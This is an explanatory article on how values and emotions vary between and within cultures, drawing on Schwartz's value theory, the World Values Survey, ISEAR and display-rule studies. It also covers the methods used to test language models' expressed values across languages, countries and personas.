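# Cultural variation in human values and emotions, and what it means for testing language models across languages

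## What are values, emotions and cultures, and how is a language model tested for them?

People everywhere want safety, freedom, pleasure and the respect of others, but they rank these differently, and societies differ in their average rankings. Societies also differ in which feelings people want to have and how openly they show them. Psychologists and sociologists have studied such differences for more than half a century, mostly with questionnaires. In the past few years, researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to see which values appear in their answers. Most of this testing is in English, as are some newer experiments in which researchers introduce an emotion such as anger and then ask the model about values. Repeating those experiments across languages and cultures has only been suggested so far, and judging that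 suggestion requires some knowledge of psychology and of how the models work.

### Values and their order

Much of this research starts from a definition by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Security and independence are values under this definition. Thirst is not a value because it is a need, and a preference for blue ties is not one because it is an attitude to one sort of object.

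Value priorities are the order of importance that a person or group gives to its values. Almost everyone would agree that security and freedom both matter, so people differ mainly in how they rank such values. The ranking matters when a choice serves one value at the expense of another. In a later summary of the theory, Schwartz (2022) adds that people are seldom aware of their values until they face a decision in which two of them conflict.

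Schwartz derived ten broad values from three requirements that every society has to meet: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the survival of the group. The ten form a circle. Going round it, with the last value next to the first, they are:

| Value | Goal | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
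| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Partly openness to change, partly self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break social expectations | Conservation |
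| Tradition | Acceptance of the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |

The positions of values on the circle reflect how they conflict or fit together when people act on them. Someone who pursues personal success will often have less time for friends who need help, so achievement and benevolence lie far apart. Accepting inherited customs gets in the way of seeking novelty, so tradition lies across from stimulation. Conformity and security are neighbours because they share the motive of protecting order. Among the four broader groups, openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. Schwartz regards the whole circle as a continuum, so the borders between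 single values are partly a matter of convenience. Because the values are related in this way, researchers can look for a pattern across them as well as at single scores. If something pushes a person towards security, the theory predicts that conformity will also rise and stimulation will fall.

Schwartz also holds that values become charged with emotion when something activates them, and he sorts them by their relation to anxiety. Security, conformity, tradition and power help people cope with a threatening or uncertain world. Self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, universalism and benevolence express motives free of anxiety, and achievement does some of both.

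Studies apply the theory at different levels of detail. Some use the ten values above, some use a later refinement that divides the same circle into nineteen narrower values, and some use the original 56-item survey. In that survey, 52 items cover the ten values and four cover a possible eleventh, spirituality. Respondents rate each item from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz's 1994 evidence came from 25,863 people in 44 countries, though most of the samples consisted of schoolteachers or university students.

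### Two ways of mapping societies

The World Values Survey (WVS) studies the values of whole populations. It has run since 1981 and covers 120 countries over seven waves of interviews, according to King's College London's *Parenting priorities* (2023). The most recent complete wave, combined with a sister survey in Europe, has answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's notice of *new dataset versions*. An eighth wave began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned into 2026 (Institute for Social Research, *WVS World Values Survey*). Researchers often use WVS data to compare language models with people because the data are free and cover so many countries.

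The World Values Survey's best-known product is the Inglehart–Welzel map, on which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel plotted each country's average answers along two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression. At the traditional end, according to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), people stress religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride, and they reject divorce and abortion. The survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains the second axis as how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin, and describes populations as moving towards the secular and self-expressive corner as they grow richer and better educated.

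The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* reproduces the five measures behind each axis. The traditional axis combines the importance of God, the acceptability of abortion, national pride, respect for authority and an index of the qualities people want in children, with obedience on the traditional side. The survival axis combines happiness, willingness to sign a petition, the acceptability of homosexuality, trust in other people, and a choice among political goals such as order and free speech. None of the survival measures concerns kin. The axis names are interpretations of answers that tend to go together, so a study that places a model near "self-expression" is reporting the model's answers on petitions, trust and the other survival measures.

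A third system comes from Geert Hofstede, who ran an opinion survey of more than 100,000 questionnaires at IBM's national subsidiaries. His system now has six dimensions: individualism, power distance (how far the less powerful accept inequality), masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Hofstede's *The 6D model of national culture* presents the country scores as rough "climate maps", with a good deal of variation inside each country.

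### Country, language and culture

All these maps use countries as their units, and countries are easily confused with cultures and languages. A country is a political unit with borders, and a language may be spoken across many of them. Culture is harder to define, but it is roughly what people learn from those around them and largely share, including norms, value priorities and ideas about what a feeling means.

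Language, country and culture don't match one to one, as a question from the World Values Survey (WVS) shows. Interviewers present a list of eleven qualities that children can learn at home and let each respondent choose up to five as especially important. In King's College London's comparison of 24 countries, 57% of Mexicans and 41% of Spaniards chose obedience, though Spanish is the main language of both countries. The figure was 12% in the United Kingdom, 21% in the United States and 58% in Nigeria. English is Nigeria's official language, but many people there grow up speaking Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or another language.

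Culture also changes over time within the same country and language. In Great Britain, the share of respondents choosing obedience fell from a peak of 50% in 1998 to 11% in 2022. Respondents could pick only five qualities, so some may have dropped one because they had come to value another more, and the share choosing hard work rose from 29% in 1990 to 48%. English text written in Britain over those years comes from people with both the earlier and the later values.

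### Emotions and the judgements behind them

Philosophers and scientists have not agreed on a definition of emotion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018), but they largely agree on what a typical episode contains. For example, a hiker who meets a grizzly bear judges it dangerous, has a racing heart and an unpleasant feeling, looks afraid, wants to run, and can't focus on anything else.

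Psychologists sort such episodes in two main ways. The first treats emotions as discrete kinds. Paul Ekman, its most influential advocate, argued that all humans have evolved six basic emotions: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Critics reply that nobody has convincingly shown that each one produces a distinct pattern of bodily responses. The second places every feeling on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. Excitement is pleasant and activated, serenity is pleasant and calm, and sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal.

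The two scales are simple, but they miss some differences between emotions. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so they land close together on the scales, yet they lead people to act quite differently. An experimenter who reports the effect of "negative, high-arousal emotion" leaves it unclear whether the emotion was anger or fear.

Emotions can be distinguished by appraisal, a person's judgement of what an event means for them. Appraisal theorists hold that this judgement, more than the event itself, gives rise to the emotion. Magda Arnold, who brought the idea into modern psychology, held that people feel fear when they judge something to be bad, not yet present and hard to avoid, and joy when they judge it to be good, present and easy to keep. Richard Lazarus later tied anger to a slight and sadness to a loss. For example, a father whose daughter turns down the career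 he chose for her may be angry if he takes it as disrespect, sad if he thinks he is losing her, or afraid if he expects her to be poor. His values influence which of these judgements he makes first.

Much of the evidence for this theory comes from people's own reports. A standing objection is that these reports may show which emotions people believe are fitting, but not what causes those emotions. The objection is stronger for research on language models, because written text is full of such beliefs.

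### How a language model comes to give an answer

A language model is a mathematical function that predicts how a text will continue. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) write this prediction as P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) = f(x₍<ₜ₎; θ) in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of models. xₜ is the next token (a word or piece of a word), x₍<ₜ₎ is all the text before it, and θ stands for the billions of adjustable numbers inside the model. The program computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the same question can get different answers, so careful testers ask each question many times.

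Training sets the numbers in two stages. In pre-training, the model processes a huge number of books, articles and websites, and the training procedure adjusts θ to improve its predictions. Whatever is common in that text becomes likely in the output. If most passages about grown children and their parents come from societies that prize independence, the model will tend to continue such passages with advice to go one's own way. Developers then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples, often with people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful replies. Ye and colleagues report that fine-tuning tends to narrow the range of values in the output, and that larger and more heavily tuned models generally score higher on socially desirable values.

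A prompt is the text that a user or researcher gives the model. Researchers studying culture can vary it in three ways. They can change the prompt language, asking the same question in Arabic instead of English. They can add a country label, such as a remark that the user lives in Egypt. Or they can assign a persona, a description of a person the model should answer as, such as a retired schoolteacher from Cairo. Personas let researchers simulate hundreds of respondents with one model, but they also make its answers less stable, which Ye and colleagues warn can undermine the test.

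### Obedience to parents, tested three ways

The simplest test is a questionnaire item, copied from a human survey and reformatted as a prompt. For obedience to parents, Schwartz's survey has "obedient" and "honoring parents and elders", both under conformity. The WVS has the list of child qualities, and also a statement that appears in EMERGE, a University of California San Diego collection of survey measures: "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud." The answer is a number from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). Such items are easy to score and allow direct comparison with people. But they do not all measure quite the same thing, since a parent who wants a six-year-old to obey may not think that a forty-year-old should. Models may also have seen the questionnaire during training, and some tend to choose an answer because of its position in the list. Ye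 and colleagues cite work in which models' answers to political surveys could become statistically random after correcting for this bias.

A dilemma with fixed options forces a trade-off between values. The prompt might describe a 25-year-old woman who has a job offer abroad but whose parents want her to stay in their town. The model must choose whether (A) she takes the job or (B) she stays. Option A serves self-direction and option B serves conformity, which are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of values. Researchers count how often the model chooses each option over many runs and many stories. They must choose the details carefully, because if a parent were sick, staying could also serve benevolence, and choosing B would no longer be evidence of conformity.

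The last form is an open request for advice with no answer options, such as "My parents want me to study medicine and I want to study music. What should I do?" This form is closest to how people use chatbots. The model may urge the user to follow their own wishes, suggest a compromise, or never treat the parents' wishes as a reason. Human raters or a second model then judge which values the reply supports, and these judgements are harder to standardise than answers on a scale. Researchers can also turn questionnaire statements into requests for advice, which changes the form but keeps the topic the same.

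The three forms may not match. Ye and colleagues find that the values a model endorses on a questionnaire often differ from those in its open-ended replies. This is similar to the gap between people's stated values and their actions.

A model has no parents, so its answer to the EMERGE item about making one's parents proud cannot describe its own life as a person's answer can. Ye and colleagues treat such answers as behaviour, meaning regular patterns in output that researchers can measure and that matter to users, whatever their cause. They do not claim that models have experiences. Schwartz's definition of a value requires a goal that holds across situations, but a model's expressed priorities can change with the wording of the prompt, so they may not qualify as values. Similarly, a paragraph about an insult may change what a model writes next about forgiveness or punishment, but this does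 not show whether the model holds values or feels anything.

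## How much do values differ between cultures?

The maps in the previous section plot each country's average answers, which don't show how much people within a country disagree. Two countries can be far apart on such a map even though many of their people give the same answers. Researchers therefore judge the size of a cultural difference by comparing it with the differences among people in the same country.

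Researchers usually express how much values differ between countries as a share of the total variance, which is the average squared distance between individual scores and the overall mean. Part of this variance comes from differences between country averages, and the rest comes from differences among people within countries. The between-country share would be 100% if all Brazilians gave one answer and all Indians another, and 0% if every country had the same average.

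### Small differences on broad values

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, applied this method to three datasets. In the first, 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries filled in Schwartz's original survey. In the second, 42,359 people from representative samples in 19 European countries answered a later questionnaire that describes imaginary people and asks respondents how similar they are to each. The third was WVS data from 84,887 people in 62 countries. According to the summary in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018), country accounted on average for only 2 to 12% of the variance between individuals.

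Fischer and Schwartz concluded that people across countries agree about value priorities more than they disagree, and that strong claims that culture determines values are wrong. Values to do with autonomy, close relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. If culture is a system of shared meanings, people should agree with their compatriots about a cultural value and differ from foreigners, and only the conformity values seemed to fit that description. They also ruled out response styles and people's habit of judging themselves against their neighbours as explanations of the results.

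The order of values is similar across countries too. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations with schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked as most important, and power, tradition and stimulation as least important. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at .80 or more with the common order. Even with a correlation of .80, several of the ten values can change places, so countries that share a broadly similar order can still differ in how they rank conformity, for example.

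It is hard to judge whether 2 to 12% is a lot without a comparison. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* compares values with personality, which few people think culture determines. It uses data from 144,857 workers, divided into 31 major language groups instead of by nationality. Language group explained 7 to 17% of the variance in values and 3 to 12% of the variance in personality, and the figures for values were not significantly larger than those for any single personality trait. The upper figure of 17% is considerable, but anyone who takes it as proof that culture determines values would have to say nearly the same of personality.

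### What a tenth of the variance looks like

Suppose that 10% of the variance in some value, such as conformity, lies between countries. Take one country whose average is one between-country standard deviation (the square root of the between-country variance) above the world mean, and another whose average is the same distance below it. If scores in both countries follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, a random person from the higher-scoring country will score higher than a random person from the other country about 68% of the time.

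1. Set the total variance to 1. The variance between countries is then 0.10 and the variance within each country is 0.90.
2. The between-country standard deviation is √0.10 ≈ 0.316. The two country averages are therefore +0.316 and −0.316, which puts them 0.632 apart.
3. Subtract the second person's score from the first person's. Over many random pairs this difference averages 0.632. Its variance is 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80, since both people vary around their own country's average, and its standard deviation is √1.80 ≈ 1.342.
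4. The person from the higher country wins whenever the difference is above zero. Zero lies 0.632 / 1.342 ≈ 0.47 standard deviations below the average difference, and about 68% of a normal distribution lies above that point.

So the person from the country with the higher average scores higher in about 68 out of 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. If ρ is the between-country share of variance, the proportion of such pairs is Φ(√(2ρ / (1 − ρ))), where Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution below a given point. A share of 2% gives 58%, and a share of 17% gives 74%.

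Countries at the extremes differ more. For one country two standard deviations above the mean and another two below it, the figure is 83%. In a set of sixty countries, perhaps one or two would lie that far out at each end. Averages are much easier to tell apart than individuals. With 1,000 respondents in each country, the gap of 0.632 in the example is about fifteen times its standard error. A map of country averages can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to any one person's values.

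### Is culture inside individuals?

The conclusion that culture has only a modest influence depends on what culture is. If it consists of values that members of a society hold in common, then a variance share of 2 to 12% is a serious problem for the idea. According to *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020), Schwartz came to treat culture as a latent property of a society, which researchers have to infer from its effects. A country's ecology and history shape its culture, which in turn influences personal values. A country's schools, courts and workplaces might all reward obedience even though many of its people care little for it. On this view, the variance share measures how deeply culture has influenced individuals' values, and a low figure does not show that the culture is weak.

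This reply makes claims about culture harder to refute with surveys. Schwartz also still estimated the latent culture by averaging individuals' answers, and Witte and colleagues object to that step. An average represents a group well only if its members have broadly similar profiles. Schwartz's own theory predicts that they will not, because someone who ranks stimulation first should rank tradition near the bottom, and vice versa. A country split evenly between people who put stimulation first and people who put tradition first could have the same averages as a country where everyone ranks both in the middle.

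Witte and colleagues propose comparing distributions instead. For each of the ten values, they set out the ideal ranking for a person who puts that value first. Someone who ranks stimulation highest should place hedonism and self-direction next, since these are its neighbours on the circle, then achievement and universalism, then power and benevolence, with security, conformity and tradition last. They assign each respondent to the type whose ideal ranking correlates best with the respondent's answers, provided the correlation is at least .50, and put everyone else in an unclassified group. They then count the people of each type in each country and compare countries by which types are most and least common.

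The method has been tested on only one continent, using two rounds of the European Social Survey. It also loses information, because two people who both put security first count as the same type even if one cares about it far more. Still, it would distinguish a country whose people are divided from one whose people are moderate, which comparing averages cannot do.

### Religion, divorce and obedience

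Schwartz's values are deliberately abstract, and countries differ much more on some specific questions. For *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*, Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015) asked students in 33 countries 281 questions from 17 sources and analysed the answers from 30 of the countries. They calculated the share of variance between countries for each question. The table lists the average share for some of their topics, with the chance from the worked example recalculated for each.

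| Topic of the questions | Average share between countries | Chance that a person from the higher country scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Religious practice and devotion | 34% | 84% |
| Ethnic nationalism | 23% | 78% |
| Everyday customs, such as where children sleep | 22% | 77% |
| Family roles and obligations | 16% | 73% |
| Moral foundations | 12% | 70% |
| Schwartz's values | 8% | 66% |
| Personality | 7% | 65% |

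Countries differed most on a question about how often people pray, meditate or study scripture in private, with country accounting for 39% of the variance. Adjusting for differences in how people use rating scales lowers the average for religion to 26%, compared with 7% for Schwartz's values. The figure for customs needs more caution because those questions asked what people in the respondent's society do, and people from the same country should agree about that more easily than about their own beliefs. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because country accounted for only 7% of the variance in similarly worded questions about how strictly a society enforces its norms.

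Representative samples show much the same contrast. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) analysed 243 questions from the latest complete wave of the World Values Survey, with 87,882 respondents in 59 countries. Country accounted for an average of 31% of the variance in answers about sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 9% for science and technology. The importance of religion varied a great deal between countries, while the importance of family hardly varied. Even on the most divisive topics, answers varied more within countries than between them.

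Palikot and colleagues suggest some explanations, which they devised after seeing the results. One is that evolution constrains some values more than others. Children everywhere die without care, so every society values family, but children can survive under many arrangements of family life and sexual behaviour. Another is that views on older parts of life, such as religion, have had longer to diverge than views on science. Neither explanation fits every topic, and the second doesn't explain why societies agree so much on what qualities children should have.

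Jackson and Medvedev's *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) reports attitudes to divorce on a scale from 0 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). In each country's most recent survey, Australians averaged 0.74 and Pakistanis 0.15. In addition, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis considered obedience an important quality in a child. The gap on obedience was larger between the United Kingdom (12%) and Nigeria (58%), as noted in the previous section.

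Even with that gap, a randomly chosen Briton and Nigerian give the same answer about obedience 44% of the time, usually because neither chose it. In 51% of pairs only the Nigerian chose obedience, and in 5% only the Briton did. If we consider only these two countries and weight them equally, the difference between them accounts for 23% of the variance in answers.

These figures matter when choosing questions to test whether a language model's answers change with the culture in the prompt. Countries often differ little on Schwartz's ten values, so a model that ranks those values almost identically for every country may be close to correct. It would clearly be wrong to give such uniform answers about divorce or prayer, where countries differ more.

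### The same value in different situations

People may agree that a value matters but associate it with different behaviour. Psychologists call the concrete examples that people connect with a value its instantiations. For instance, according to research that Hanel and colleagues review, Turkish respondents value equality as much as other Europeans do but support equality between men and women less strongly. In most of the European countries studied, people who cared more about equality in general also cared more about gender equality, but in Turkey the relation was slightly negative.

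Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values were important. Roughly 25 to 45 people in each country responded for each of the 23 values. For obedience, 21 of 33 Brazilians mentioned obeying parents, while no single example was given by as many as half of the British respondents. For protecting the environment, 62% of Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3% of Indians.

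These were among the clearest contrasts. In every country, most examples came from a minority of respondents, so people also differed from their compatriots. The Indian results are hard to interpret because the students answered in English, and many of their replies were short or difficult to understand. Earlier rating-scale studies in the same university departments had worked well, so the researchers suspect that the students' English was good enough for ticking boxes but not for describing situations.

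A second study therefore left India out and asked 677 Brazilian and British students to match 138 examples to values. For each example, students chose from six values and a "don't know" option. The Brazilians matched 94 of the examples to the intended value and the British group matched 110 of 137, a difference that was not statistically significant. People could usually recognise an example from the other country even if they would not have thought of it themselves. This supports the view that the abstract meaning of most values is shared and that countries differ more in which examples come to mind.

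People in the two countries did, however, connect a few examples with different values. Travelling was connected with pleasure by 84% of the Brazilian group and with freedom by 75% of the British group. For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 84% of the Brazilians chose self-discipline and 83% of the British chose freedom. In Schwartz's system, self-discipline is part of conformity and freedom is part of self-direction, so the two groups placed this behaviour on opposite sides of the circle. Anyone who wrote a dilemma that treats independence from the crowd as a sign of self-direction would misinterpret the Brazilian answers.

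### Who answers the questions

Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan criticised psychology in 2010 for relying on samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Saucier and colleagues note that much cross-cultural research has the same problem. To counter it, they surveyed countries that together hold about two thirds of the world's population. But their respondents were students, so although the sample was less Western than usual, it was just as educated.

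Education and Western values tend to go together. Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna analysed World Values Survey data from nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries, according to the London School of Economics announcement *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026). In 70% of the countries, more educated people were significantly closer to Americans in their values than less educated people were. Russians with a degree, for example, were much closer to Americans than Russians with little schooling were. Education did not bring people closer to China, Russia or India in the same way, and higher income and social status did not have the same association with Western values. Muthukrishna warns that researchers who compare students in Nairobi or São Paulo with students in New York may badly underestimate how different the cultures are.

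Student samples are therefore better evidence for differences than for similarities. If students in two countries disagree about religion, the rest of the population probably does too, but if they agree about freedom, that may be because both groups have spent years in similar schools. This weakens the evidence from Saucier and colleagues' low figure for Schwartz's values and from the student results in Schwartz and Bardi. It matters less for Fischer and Schwartz, who also found more agreement than disagreement in representative samples.

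A questionnaire developed mostly with WEIRD respondents can miss differences between cultures. Moral foundations theory holds that people judge right and wrong on several separate grounds, and its original questionnaire measures care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Psychologists developed that questionnaire largely with American and other Western respondents. Mohammad Atari and colleagues revised it in *Morality beyond the WEIRD* (2023) with data from 25 populations, and found that fairness was better treated as two foundations: equality, or the same treatment and outcomes for everyone, and proportionality, or rewards that match what each person contributed. With a single fairness score, a society that favors equal shares could look identical to one that favors rewards based on contribution. Relationships between the foundations also varied between populations.

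### Are national values growing apart?

Early theories of modernisation predicted that trade, industry and mass media would make values more alike. Jackson and Medvedev tested this with WVS data from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They took the 40 questions about values that every wave included, put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated each country's average on each question. The standard deviation of these averages shows how far apart countries are, so a rise from one wave to the next means that countries are diverging.

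Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread between countries grew by 141% for the acceptability of homosexuality, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for obedience in children. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, a later discussion of the results, reports a 28% increase across all 40 questions. The spread grew most on questions that set individual freedom against obedience to the group, and most of the growth came from a widening gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

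When the WVS first surveyed Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis thought obedience was important in a child. The Australian figure then fell by about half, while the Pakistani figure rose by about half. On divorce, Pakistan's average barely moved from its initial 0.10, while Australia's rose well above its initial 0.45. Countries can also diverge while all moving in the same direction, if some move faster. This may reconcile this divergence with an earlier comparison of 18 countries, which found a general shift towards the values of rich, individualist societies.

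The WVS has added countries, and a more varied set of countries would produce a larger spread even if nobody's values had changed. To check for this, Jackson and Medvedev repeated the analysis on 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were further from the world's typical answers in both later decades than in the 1990s. The divergence may have slowed, however. On the seven questions with the largest increases, most of the growth came in the first five waves, and the spread then levelled off.

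Although values have diverged worldwide, countries within the same region have grown more alike, and geographical distance has become a better predictor of how similar two countries' values are. Countries with similar income per person have also held similar values throughout the forty years.

The percentages describe the distance between country averages, so they don't translate directly into the variance shares discussed earlier. A 42% rise in the standard deviation of the averages doubles the variance between countries. If differences between countries accounted for 5% of the variance on a question in 1981, and the variance within each country stayed the same, they would now account for just under 10%.

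## How do emotions differ between cultures, and how are they tied to values?

Emotions also vary between cultures. Cultures can differ in which events cause an emotion, how it feels, how people show it, what words they have for it and how much they want to feel it. Researchers who find agreement on one of these may still find large differences on another. For example, two people from different societies might each win a competition. One feels only joy and cheers, while the other also worries about the losers and looks at the floor. Their languages may have no matching words for what they feel, and they may disagree about whether excitement is desirable at all.

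### The dispute over universality

In the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists mostly fell into two camps on whether emotions are universal, according to the Stanford psychologist Jeanne Tsai (*The Cultural Shaping of Emotion (and Other Feelings)*). Universalists held that all humans have the same emotions because emotions evolved in response to our distant ancestors' surroundings. Social constructivists replied that humans also evolved to adapt, and that their emotions should differ because they live in such different surroundings. In this view, an emotion can seem automatic and natural simply because people seldom notice their own culture's influence.

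In the 1970s, Paul Ekman, who argued for six basic emotions, tested whether people in different cultures recognize the same emotions in faces. He and Wallace Friesen photographed people posing emotional expressions, and colleagues around the world asked local participants to match each face to a word from a translated list. People in every culture did better than chance, but not equally well. In the United States, 95% of participants matched a smile with happiness, compared with 69% in Sumatra. For disgust, 86% of participants in the United States matched the word with a wrinkled nose, compared with 60% in Japan.

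Each side can cite these results. The Sumatrans would not have reached 69% by guessing, so they must have shared some understanding of smiles with the Americans, but the gap of 26 percentage points also needs explaining. The method probably raised agreement, since people who choose from a short list can pick the least bad word. Ekman attributed the gaps to display rules, which are social norms about when and to whom people may show an emotion. These rules explain differences in what people show more directly than differences in what they recognise. In *Facial Expressions* (Ekman, 1999), he conceded that thirty years of research had sharpened the argument but had not convinced everyone.

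In 1991 the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama shifted attention from faces to the self. They argued that people in North America mostly think of a person as distinct from others and much the same in every situation, while people in East Asia mostly think of a person as connected to others and responsive to the situation. In an earlier experiment by Cousins, American and Japanese students completed the sentence "I am ..." twenty times. The Americans more often wrote traits, such as "friendly", and the Japanese more often wrote roles, such as "a daughter". If the self differs in this way, emotions should differ too, because people who want to influence others have a reason to express their feelings, while people who want to fit in have a reason to hold them back.

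In an interview for Hidden Brain's *Decoding Emotions*, Batja Mesquita, a psychologist at the University of Leuven, describes the Pixar film *Inside Out*, in which the same five emotions sit at a control panel in everyone's head and drive what people do. She suggests that most of the world would have made a film called "Outside In", in which emotions happen mainly between people and consist largely of acts, and the situation determines how one needs to feel and behave.

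Mesquita's doubts began with data that she at first dismissed. In Amsterdam, she asked Dutch people and immigrants from Turkey and Surinam to list as many emotion words as they could. The Turkish and Surinamese groups listed many behaviours, such as crying, laughing, helping and yelling, and she assumed they had not understood what an emotion was. Some years later, Japanese participants could not make sense of a question about how intense their emotion had been, so she and a colleague asked how important the situation was to them instead.

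These stories include no figures, but they show a weakness in much of the evidence for universality. A researcher who starts with a fixed list of emotions will find only the emotions on that list. But someone who lists "crying" as an emotion may feel much the same sadness as someone who lists "sadness".

Part of the dispute is about definitions. If an emotion is an inner state, then crying and helping are its effects, and two cultures can share the state while differing in the effects. If an emotion is something people do together, then a difference in conduct is a difference in the emotion itself. Surveys can show how much people's reports differ between countries, and which parts of an emotion differ most, but they can't settle which definition is better.

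### Events and feelings

The best-known survey of this kind is the International Study of Emotion Antecedents and Reactions (ISEAR), which 2,921 people in 37 countries completed. Each person recalled one situation for each of seven emotions, which were joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. They rated how intense each emotion was and how long it lasted, ticked their bodily symptoms and expressions on a checklist, reported how much they had tried to control the emotion, and answered questions about how they had judged the situation.

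The main survey supporting the view that emotions are universal is *Evidence for universality and cultural variation of differential emotion response patterning* (Scherer and Wallbott, 1994). It found large differences between the seven emotions it studied, and these differences followed a stable pattern across countries. Scherer and Wallbott concluded that emotions are highly universal, but they also saw important cultural differences in what triggers an emotion and in how people regulate, represent and share it.

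In *Evidence for Universality in Phenomenological Emotion Response System Coherence*, Matsumoto, Nezlek and Koopmann (2007) later reanalyzed the ISEAR answers, dividing the variance within and between countries as other researchers have done for values. Over 90% of the variance lay within countries for every measure and every emotion, and over 95% for most. Country therefore explained about as little of the variance as it does for broad values, or even less. The parts of an emotion also went together in a similar way across countries. For all seven emotions, people who had felt the emotion more intensely reported more crying, shouting or other nonverbal expression and more bodily symptoms.

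Matsumoto and colleagues take this second result as evidence against a strong constructivist view. A culture might teach its members to report less anger, but it is harder to see why so many cultures would teach the same connection between a feeling, a racing heart and a raised voice. *A Half-Century Assessment of the Study of Culture and Emotion* (Matsumoto and Wilson, 2022) extends the claim of universality to the events that precede emotions and the judgements people make about them.

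Matsumoto and colleagues found no moderate cultural influence on these connections, but this is weak evidence that none exists. With only 36 countries in the main analysis, they estimated a 41% chance of detecting one. The answers may also reflect what people believe about emotions. When Rimé and colleagues asked students to describe the typical bodily changes in each emotion, the students gave the same profiles as people who recalled real episodes. Breugelmans and colleagues later found similar profiles in two groups with very little exposure to Western culture. This makes a shared Western stereotype less likely, though people everywhere may form similar beliefs about fear because fear is similar everywhere.

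ISEAR also doesn't show whether the same event causes the same emotion in different cultures, because respondents started with an emotion and supplied an event to fit it. Almost anyone can remember being angry, but the remark that angered a Brazilian might not anger a Finn. To test this, researchers have to start with the event.

According to Tsai, several teams have found that people in East Asia are more likely than North Americans to feel bad as well as good when something good happens. For example, they may worry after winning an important competition. Tsai suggests one reason is that people with an interdependent sense of self consider how their success will affect others. She also cites a greater tolerance of contradiction in East Asian thinking.

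Differences can also arise between two Western countries. After Mesquita moved to the United States, she was disappointed when American guests thanked her for a lovely dinner. In her experience, close friends in the Netherlands didn't thank each other, so she took their thanks as a sign of distance. Appraisal theory, which traces emotions to people's judgements of events, can explain her reaction by the different meanings she and her guests gave to thanking someone. This explanation doesn't require disappointment itself to feel different to Dutch and American people.

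Bodily reactions seem to vary less. Tsai and her colleagues asked European Americans and Hmong Americans, whose families come from Southeast Asia, to relive emotional episodes. The two groups had similar physiological responses. They also reported equally intense happiness, pride and love, but the European Americans smiled more often and more broadly. Both groups lived in the United States, so the comparison may understate differences between people in different countries.

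### Showing an emotion

Researchers usually study display rules by asking what people should do. *Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?* (Yeung, Lun and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study in which Matsumoto, Yoo and Fontaine asked participants how someone who feels a certain emotion towards a certain person should behave. The options ranged from showing more than they feel to hiding the feeling or covering it with another expression. Such studies have found wide differences between countries, and culture has mattered more for negative emotions than for positive ones. The usual explanation is that individualist societies encourage expression and collectivist ones restrain it.

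People may not act as they think one should, so Yeung and colleagues asked 12,549 people in 48 nations and regions how often they felt each of 30 emotions and how often they expressed it, on a scale from 1 (never) to 9 (all the time). They subtracted the feeling rating from the expression rating and reported the difference in standard deviations. Zero means people show emotions as often as they feel them, and a negative number means they show them less often.

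People almost everywhere showed less emotion than they felt, especially when the emotion was negative. The average gap between emotion shown and emotion felt was −0.24 for positive emotions and −0.60 for negative ones. For negative emotions, it ranged from −0.13 in Ghana to −1.16 in Switzerland.

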